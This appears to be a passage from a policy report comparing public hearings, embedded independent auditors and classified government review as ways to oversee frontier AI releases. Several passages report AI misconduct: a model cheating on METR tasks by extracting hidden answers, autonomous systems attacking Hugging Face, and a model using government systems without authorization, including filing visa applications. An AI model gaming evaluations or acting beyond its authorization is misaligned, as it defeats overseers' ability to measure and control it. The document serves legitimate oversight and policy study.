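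The Fable 5 episode could have gone similarly. At a hearing, the company that found the jailbreak would have had to present its evidence in front of Anthropic, which could have disputed how serious the problem was or explained how to fix it. Disclosing a working jailbreak in public would be dangerous, so part of this exchange would probably have to be closed.

Hearings also let affected people speak. A hearing on a hiring tool would include the job applicants whom AI Now describes, and one on a model that is good at finding software flaws might include a hospital's security staff. Sexton proposes giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access to new models first. Those defenders could tell a panel how much time they need to fix their systems, and researchers who want to use the model could explain how a delay would affect their work.

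This argument is weaker for AI than for drugs. The patients who spoke about camizestrant knew they had the disease and could describe living with it. A frontier model might affect almost anyone, mostly in ways they can't yet describe. Half an hour of four-minute statements would go largely to already organized groups. A hearing would still be better than not letting the public speak, but it would be a poor way to find out what the public wants.

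The public record is a better reason for open hearings. AI Now wants documentation requirements to cover the regulator as well as the companies, so that the regulator's leaders can't use secrecy to avoid second-guessing. FDA approved camizestrant after its committee had voted against the drug, and anyone who thinks this was a mistake can read the reviewers' objections, the members' reasons and the vote. Outsiders have no comparable record of the Fable 5 order. If a model later contributes to a disaster, a hearing transcript would also show whether anyone had warned of it and how the developer answered.

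Developers might value equal treatment most. When a regulator has to publish a notice, an agenda and the question for the panel, it can't easily hold two similar models to different standards without somebody noticing. FDA's practice is a poor example here because the agency mostly chooses which drugs go before a committee. An AI regulator with the same freedom could send one company's model to a public hearing and approve a rival's without one, which would bring back Sexton's problem in a new form.

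A fixed trigger for hearings would help because developers could work out in advance whether a model would meet it. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, one of its sponsors. AI Now had criticized a threshold of this kind two years earlier because the risks of an AI system depend closely on where people use it. Both points seem right, so a hearing rule might need a computing threshold and a way to add smaller models that testing shows to be dangerous.

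Supporters of openness also expect it to build trust. Sexton asks whether the public can trust a model after so much "whiplash and uncertainty". But he reasons from one episode, and AI Now from a discussion among experts, so neither has measured whether public hearings raise trust or improve decisions.

### The three bills

By early December 2026, three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress or about to be. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three proposals would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

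| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

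An independent verification organization is the kind of licensed private auditor that Sexton discusses.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. When its sponsors published an outline on November 19, they promised safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Beyer invited feedback on the bill, but the announcement contains nothing about public notice, comment or a hearing when a particular model is under review. The sponsors also promised "due process", which might let a developer contest an order against it, though the government could hear such a challenge in private.

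Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, he had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, who would evaluate risks, report them and ensure transparency (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill seems the easiest of the three to combine with a hearing, because a regulator would have to approve each model and a panel could advise the regulator just before the decision. As Hashim and colleagues note, the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does under a framework the White House has not published.

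The FRONTIER Act, at least in its original form, gives more detail on publication. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced that version on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, it would have developers publish transparency reports, with redactions allowed for trade secrets, public safety and national security. The last two grounds go beyond the commercial and privacy interests that FDA's redactions protect, and would give a developer an explicit basis for removing a working method of attack.

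The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes other ways the July bill would inform or involve outsiders. The regulator would keep a public registry of developers, and GAO would report every year on whether the auditors were independent. Members of the public could report incidents through a confidential channel. A worried engineer could use it to pass on a warning, but the developer would not have to answer in public.

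Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, says the regulator would also have to write rules for safety frameworks and for licensing auditors. AI Now points out that federal agencies normally have to publish draft rules and take comments on them. The public would therefore probably get a formal say in how auditors test models in general, but not necessarily a chance to comment on a particular model before its release.

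Sexton found a more basic gap in the July bill. An auditor that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. But the bill didn't require anyone to decide before each release whether to block it, so a panel would have had no scheduled decision to advise on. Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal cosponsor.

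Hashim and colleagues report no hearing on individual models in any of the three bills, but their comparison is short, so this is only weak evidence about the full texts. If Congress wanted hearings, it would not have to invent a procedure, because FACA would ordinarily apply to an outside committee that advised a regulator in the Commerce Department. Finding someone to argue with the developer would be harder.

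### Who would oppose the developer

FDA's Mirat Shah could challenge AstraZeneca because her team had the company's data and the expertise to reanalyze it, and because her agency could keep the drug off the market. The pharmacist Ming-Hei Tai made some similar criticisms from the public microphone, but nobody had to answer him. If a panel reviewed a frontier model without agency reviewers, all of the developer's critics would be in Tai's position, and the hearing could easily become a promotional event where the developer takes questions.

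AI Now puts most weight on FDA's power to refuse approval. Companies comply because they can't market a drug without that approval, and the agency has considerably less power over them once a drug is on sale. Some opponents of AI regulation object to this kind of power. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, call licensing "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Their objection would not apply to a voluntary, purely advisory hearing, but a developer that expected hard questions would probably skip one. A useful hearing therefore needs at least some of the power that Thierer and Chilson oppose.

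The obvious candidate for Shah's role is CAISI, which already tests models. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year for it. AI Now puts FDA's 2024 budget at $7.2 billion, 480 times CAISI's. The comparison is crude, since FDA also oversees food, cosmetics and medical devices, but it gives some idea of how far CAISI is from being able to reanalyze every developer's evidence. Developers can also stop cooperating with CAISI at any time.

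CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the government's AI testing division had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which calls the division the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, says the division's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reviewers who have stopped publishing cannot easily contradict a developer in public, and they might hesitate to object even in private if the White House wanted a model released.

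The SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating a counterpart to FDA's reviewers. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A hearing would also require the evaluators to write their own briefing document and present it even when the Secretary disagreed. FDA's leaders can also overrule their reviewers, as Janet Woodcock did when she approved Exondys 51, but in that case the public could learn that the reviewers had unanimously objected.

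Under the other two bills, private auditors would do the testing. They could have the data and the expertise, but the developer would pay them, and Sexton warns that badly designed rules could turn them into rubber stamps. At a hearing, an auditor would have to criticize its own client in front of other potential clients. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. If the clearinghouse also chose the evaluator for each model, an auditor could oppose a developer without risking its next contract. The clearinghouse could not refuse a release, so the Commerce Department would still have to make that decision.

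Rival developers and academic researchers could add evidence, as the company that found the Fable 5 jailbreak did. Rivals have the expertise and a strong motive to look for flaws, though they also gain if a competitor's release is delayed by a month. Neither group would have the developer's internal test logs, so they would be more useful as witnesses than as the main opponent.

Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act soon, government evaluators would not be ready to take part in a hearing for some time. Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, while most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. In the meantime, the government could stop a release, much as it stopped Fable 5, without having reviewers who could explain the decision in public.

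## The case for confidential review by independent auditors

Developers can let outsiders check their work without waiting for Congress. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the company, see some of what its own safety staff see, and publish conclusions with confidential material removed. Neither arrangement includes a hearing. Supporters of this approach think the public mostly needs a verdict it has good reason to trust, because much of the evidence is legitimately secret and requires expertise to interpret.

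METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had trouble interpreting its results when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures how long software tasks take human experts, then estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. This model cheated unusually often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, and used other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. An outsider with the same logs could easily have published either estimate.

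### What auditors would see and publish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for confidential review. It proposes that private auditors verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. Its 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in the paper, include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. All three organizations have since agreed to do this kind of work, so the proposal comes partly from people who would carry it out.

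The auditors would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by a model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company as well as its models, because a model can do damage before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before the final version of a model existed, so a test of the final version or an FDA-style hearing just before release would have come too late.

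To find such problems, auditors would need to see how a model works internally, how the company trained it and how it divides its computing power among projects. They would also read governance records and interview staff. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read it, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarize information that the company can't share directly.

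The company's board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report. Everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version, which would still give the audit's scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company could correct factual errors but should have no undue influence over the conclusions. The report would state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and would lapse when they no longer did, since a developer may change a model within weeks, unlike a tablet, which stays the same after FDA approves it.

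Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Level 1, which they recommend as a minimum for frontier AI, reflects the best of current practice. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only a level 4 audit could rule out that the company had deceived the auditors about something important.

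For now, a careful auditor can report that the evidence it saw supports the company's claims, but it can't guarantee that the company showed it everything relevant. This significantly limits how far the auditor's conclusions can be trusted.

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. Accounting is a mixed precedent, though. Enron chose and paid its outside auditor, and after the company collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

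### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has given an evaluator more access than OpenAI has. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), the company explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't share everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It therefore gave a team from METR what it called employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

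*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. METR's staff have company laptops, desks in the office and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company can't veto a METR report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

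Two METR publications from November 5 give some idea of what such access produces. Both concern how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because some researchers fear that AI systems will start improving themselves faster than people can manage.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

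In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without an outside reader, the public would probably not have learned about the more cautious private wording or the dispute over the threshold.

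According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted from public view most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

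For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, whereas the October terms allow redactions only in narrow categories. The difference may be because the assessment ran under a separate agreement. Readers of an audit report need to know which right applied, because a company with the broader one can remove nearly anything that made the audit worth doing.

Redactions have not always been this heavy. In the spring, METR studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Auditors can also influence what a company itself publishes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with METR's updated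 review. METR published both versions of its review and explained the differences.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI used to have more power over what METR could publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under an ordinary nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

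In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make the models safer.

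The fourth assessor, Transluce, has published its terms in unusual detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect behavior such as deception. The nonprofit's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and transcripts from earlier tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

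Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction may matter more, since outsiders have no other way to check an unreleased model. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take complaints about access or redactions to this committee.

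OpenAI can also ask an assessor to delay publication. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one of the seven principles OpenAI had published for this kind of work in September gave the company time to fix problems first. A delay is reasonable if an assessor has found a way around a safeguard, because attackers could use the report before OpenAI had fixed the flaw. A delay is harder to justify if the assessor has found that OpenAI's tests are poor.

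The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's terms, which include an extra rule about what OpenAI employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof, such as a log, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

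Several researchers thought these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before the two have a substantive conversation. This might well deter an employee who has something awkward to report.

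OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Transluce doesn't dispute the main criticism, and told its readers that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but he too concluded that it had not kept Altman's pledge.

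### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

The accord contained four commitments but no dates. Early in December, the six companies agreed to a timetable with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

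| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check that the company is complying |

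The commitments are voluntary, and the timetable sets no deadline for finishing or publishing an audit. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that starts work in the spring and reports only to the board.

The timetable may still matter for companies that have said less about outside review than Anthropic and OpenAI. It also creates sudden demand for auditors. Brundage and colleagues warned in January that the supply of auditors needed to grow quickly without losing quality, which is difficult with a deadline a few weeks away. A company in a hurry may have to choose between a busy specialist and a large firm with plenty of staff but less experience of frontier models.

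### Auditors and advisory committees compared

An auditor and an FDA advisory committee both bring in outside experts, but under quite different conditions.

| | FDA advisory committee | Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | FDA | The developer |
| Who pays? | The government, which employs most members part-time | Arrangements vary; Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
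| What do they see? | Full briefing documents, and other relevant FDA records on request | Internal models, records and staff, as far as the developer allows |
| Do disagreements become public? | Yes, through the discussion, vote and any minority report | Often, though the developer may redact the evidence |
| May anyone else speak? | Yes, at the open public hearing | There is no public session |

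Auditors can see more than advisory committee members can. A committee member could ask FDA for the raw data on camizestrant, but could not sit in AstraZeneca's offices for four months and talk with its statisticians. METR's staff at Anthropic can do something close to that. They are more like FDA's reviewers than its committee members, except that FDA's reviewers work for an agency that can refuse approval.

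Auditors look weakest in the first row of the table. AstraZeneca had no say in which nine people voted on its drug, whereas OpenAI chose its four assessors and must also approve the individual Transluce employees who work on site. OpenAI can screen those employees for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a drug company with the same power over FDA's committee would attract a good deal of suspicion.

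### Can a guest be independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, it is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has there. As evidence of closeness, he quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. He writes that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

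He also objects to Anthropic's comparison between METR and the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. This objection is hard to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic volunteered to let METR in and could presumably change its mind. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, raised a similar problem about the British government's AI Security Institute, which also depends on developers' cooperation. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, or action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's.

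Gyges made the charge of closeness in September, and in November METR published a partial disagreement with Anthropic. METR had also disclosed its social ties itself. One partial disagreement is modest evidence against the charge, but an auditor that wanted only to please the company it was reviewing would not have looked for one.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, because fees from a developer put pressure on them. In the meantime, they would have auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a friendly auditor. Anthropic agrees that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially.

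Transluce refuses fees, but it isn't entirely independent of OpenAI. It hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment with broader access, and OpenAI will decide the terms. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. That work might make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an audit.

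A law requiring audits would reduce some of these problems, because a developer could not stop the audits after a bad report. But the developer might still choose and pay the auditor unless Congress gave those jobs to someone else, such as the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed.

### Conclusions without the evidence

The deepest objection comes from Cotra (2026), who works at METR but is writing for herself. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that talk of auditing is premature. Accountants check a company's books against settled rules, but there are no settled rules for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and developers' claims on the subject are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. She thinks the world needs far more evidence about the risk before it needs verdicts.

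She wants evaluators to publish as much of that evidence as possible. Developers would learn about each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less than its employees from rapid progress, could join the debate over what counts as safe. Readers could also judge the evaluators. If an auditor publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell whether the investigation was thorough, and a developer can get away with hiring a friendly firm.

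This contradicts the idea that outsiders need conclusions more than details. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol support her as much as the case for experts. Readers know how uncertain the result was only because METR published the figures for each way of counting the cheating. If METR had published a single number with a note that experts had reviewed it, other researchers would have had nothing to question.

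Cotra accepts that full openness isn't possible, because evaluators have limited time and companies have intellectual property to protect. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods but left out the prompts and code its investigators used. Brundage and colleagues would add that many details ought to stay confidential, and that a redacted report from someone who has seen everything is better than a full account of what the company chose to disclose. Both sides would publish more than developers do now. They disagree about how much evidence an auditor should have to show before people believe its findings. The answer depends partly on whether evaluators can remove hazardous details and still leave enough evidence to support their conclusions.

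Auditors have not claimed that their work can replace public scrutiny. Transluce writes that embedded assessments "cannot supplant" other forms of transparency and oversight, and it plans to keep doing fully public research. Apollo Research considers it essential that its agreement lets it explain publicly what it couldn't examine. Such explanations help readers decide how far to trust a report, but don't give them enough information to challenge its findings. The pharmacist who opposed camizestrant could criticize the design of AstraZeneca's trial because he knew what it was, but an equally expert critic of METR's November assessment would have to guess at most of the important evidence.

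## The case for classified review by government

An embedded auditor can read a developer's records but not the government's. METR's staff would not normally know, for instance, that a foreign hacking group has already broken into a power company's network. An intelligence agency might know, but might be unable to explain how it knows without revealing its sources. This is a good reason for officials with security clearances to test frontier models. In 2026 the US government set up a voluntary system for such testing.

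### What cleared officials can do

Suppose a model finds a flaw in the software that runs a city's water pumps. Its developer might call the flaw minor, because an attacker would first have to get into the utility's network. An analyst who reads intercepted messages might know that a foreign group got in months ago and is looking for exactly this flaw. The analyst would rightly rate the same test result as urgent. The government couldn't explain why in a public briefing document without revealing to the group that someone was reading its messages.

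Cleared testers can also work with dangerous material. They could let a model attack a copy of a military network, or see whether it rediscovers flaws the government knows about but has not disclosed. Keeping the test secret also protects the result. A developer that had seen the problems could train its model on them, even by accident, and the score would then be a poor measure of the model's abilities. Some critics of the government's secrecy accept this part of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, quotes Neil Chilson, an opponent of AI licensing, conceding that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark.

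Private review also gives defenders a head start. If officials learn that a model can break into common hospital software, they can tell the manufacturer before anyone else gets the model. At a public hearing, attackers would learn of the weakness at the same time as the hospitals, which need time to install a patch. Developers have already given defenders this kind of head start. As Gizmodo reported, Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a limited group of organizations so they could look for security flaws, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in widely used cryptography before telling the public.

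A head start helps only if officials pass on what they learn. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs the American tests, both collects foreign intelligence and protects government systems. A flaw in another country's software is useful for collecting intelligence until somebody fixes it. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the NSA has warned the manufacturer.

### The order of June 2, 2026

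The government was already testing some models before their release. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had publicly compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI".

The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 is much milder than that. An unsigned draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some people in the industry wanted 14. Trump settled on 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works roughly like this:

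1. NSA, the Treasury Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of NSA decides, in consultation with CISA and White House officials.
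3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". This access comes with protections for the developer's intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The partners get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

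Trump's order does not let the government refuse a release at any step, and it rules out using this process to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". FDA can keep a drug off the market, but NSA can only designate a model as covered, and the order does not require NSA to tell the public when it does. FACA's open-meeting rules would not give outsiders access either, as long as the reviewers are all full-time government employees.

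The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Defenders would depend on it for their head start. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports doubts about whether the people running the system can handle the volume of flaws that AI finds, and whether a single platform listing unfixed flaws would become a target.

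The tests leave two large gaps. They measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The case for cleared testers is arguably strongest in biology, because the human body can't be patched the way software can. The government has also exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it as it could one that runs on its own computers. Officials told companies in August that the exemption might change.

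### How voluntary the system is

Developers can legally decline to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, find no penalties for declining, but they warn that a company that does so might be worse placed to win government contracts, get early help from federal cybersecurity programs or become a trusted partner. They also advise developers to make sure some staff can get security clearances, because a company with no cleared staff would struggle to discuss its own results.

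Companies have a less formal reason to cooperate. The export controls that stopped Fable 5 in June also covered Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the government worked with the company on security before lifting them. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6's release on July 9, and that Google gave it a cybersecurity model before releasing the model later that month. Export controls come from separate laws, so the order's promise not to create a licensing system doesn't limit them. A developer deciding in August whether to accept a voluntary review would have had Anthropic's experience in mind.

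Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in September to obtain the government's rules, goes further and alleges that the executive branch is deciding "which models may be released, when, and to whom". The evidence for "to whom" is fairly good. The government has since acknowledged 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The oldest dates from June 25, five weeks before the government finished its rules. These records don't show that officials control releases to the general public, and the Fable 5 episode is still the best evidence that they sometimes can.

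One part of the system became mandatory in October, at least on paper. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had used government and other systems without authorization. Among other things, a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. The department processed none of them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported that the White House's AI task force would require companies to report and fix such incidents. The task force called this a national security obligation but named no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

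Giving the government a model before release is still voluntary, and so are the promises to hire auditors under the White House accord. According to Faegre Drinker, Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties.

### The framework nobody outside has read

The order outlines the process, and the working rules are in a separate document, the voluntary framework. A White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" of August 1, but the White House wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials previewed it to a selected group of companies. The order does not require the White House to publish the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework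 under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not intend to do so and declined to comment.

Sources told Mitchell that officials kept the document secret for two reasons: national security and because it was still evolving. The second reason is weak, because FDA also revises its published guidance and puts a date on each version. It is also hard to reconcile with the document being complete by the deadline, although officials may have meant only that they would update it as the technology changed.

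Protect Democracy requested the framework under FOIA on August 7 and sued on September 1. It later agreed to narrow its request to four things: the framework, the terms for joining the clearinghouse, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the whole arrangement. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied for itself and the other defendants. It had found 30 records with 60 pages in all, and it withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list that came with the letter:

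| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 pages | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privilege |
| Draft executive order, May 24 | 7 pages | Privilege |
| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners | 46 pages | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

The privileges cover communications with the president, internal deliberations and legal advice. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate out any part of the records for release.

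This claim is plausible for the names of the trusted partners. The government says they come from confidential customer lists, and a thief could use them to work out which hospital or bank had a copy of an unreleased model. It is harder to believe that the claim holds for every sentence of the framework, because Trump had already published the main steps. FOIA generally requires all agencies, including FDA, to release whatever they can separate from the protected passages. The government offered the draft order as the record that covers the legal authority for the framework, so the public can't see the legal reasoning either.

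Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own FOIA request, told Mitchell that final decisions like this one are "textbook public records" and that the agencies involved have no executive privilege. The government takes the opposite view in its letter. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the dispute by early November. The framework was still unpublished in December, when Hashim and colleagues compared the three AI bills.

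### Who has seen the rules

Twenty-eight organizations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to Trump on September 9 to ask him to publish the framework. The signers included groups that seldom agree, such as Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, and Public Citizen, which brought the eye lens case.

The signatories concede that the government may have legitimate reasons to keep some portions of the framework secret. They want its standards, requirements, structure and operating details disclosed, and they argue that Congress needs these too while it writes its own AI laws. They also argue that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes this its central complaint.

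Suppose a startup has a model that is good at finding software flaws. OpenAI can look up how to request a designation and what it must hand over, and plan its release around that, while the startup has to guess. A customer such as a bank may prefer the supplier that already knows how to get clearance. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody really understood what would put a model "in the penalty box".

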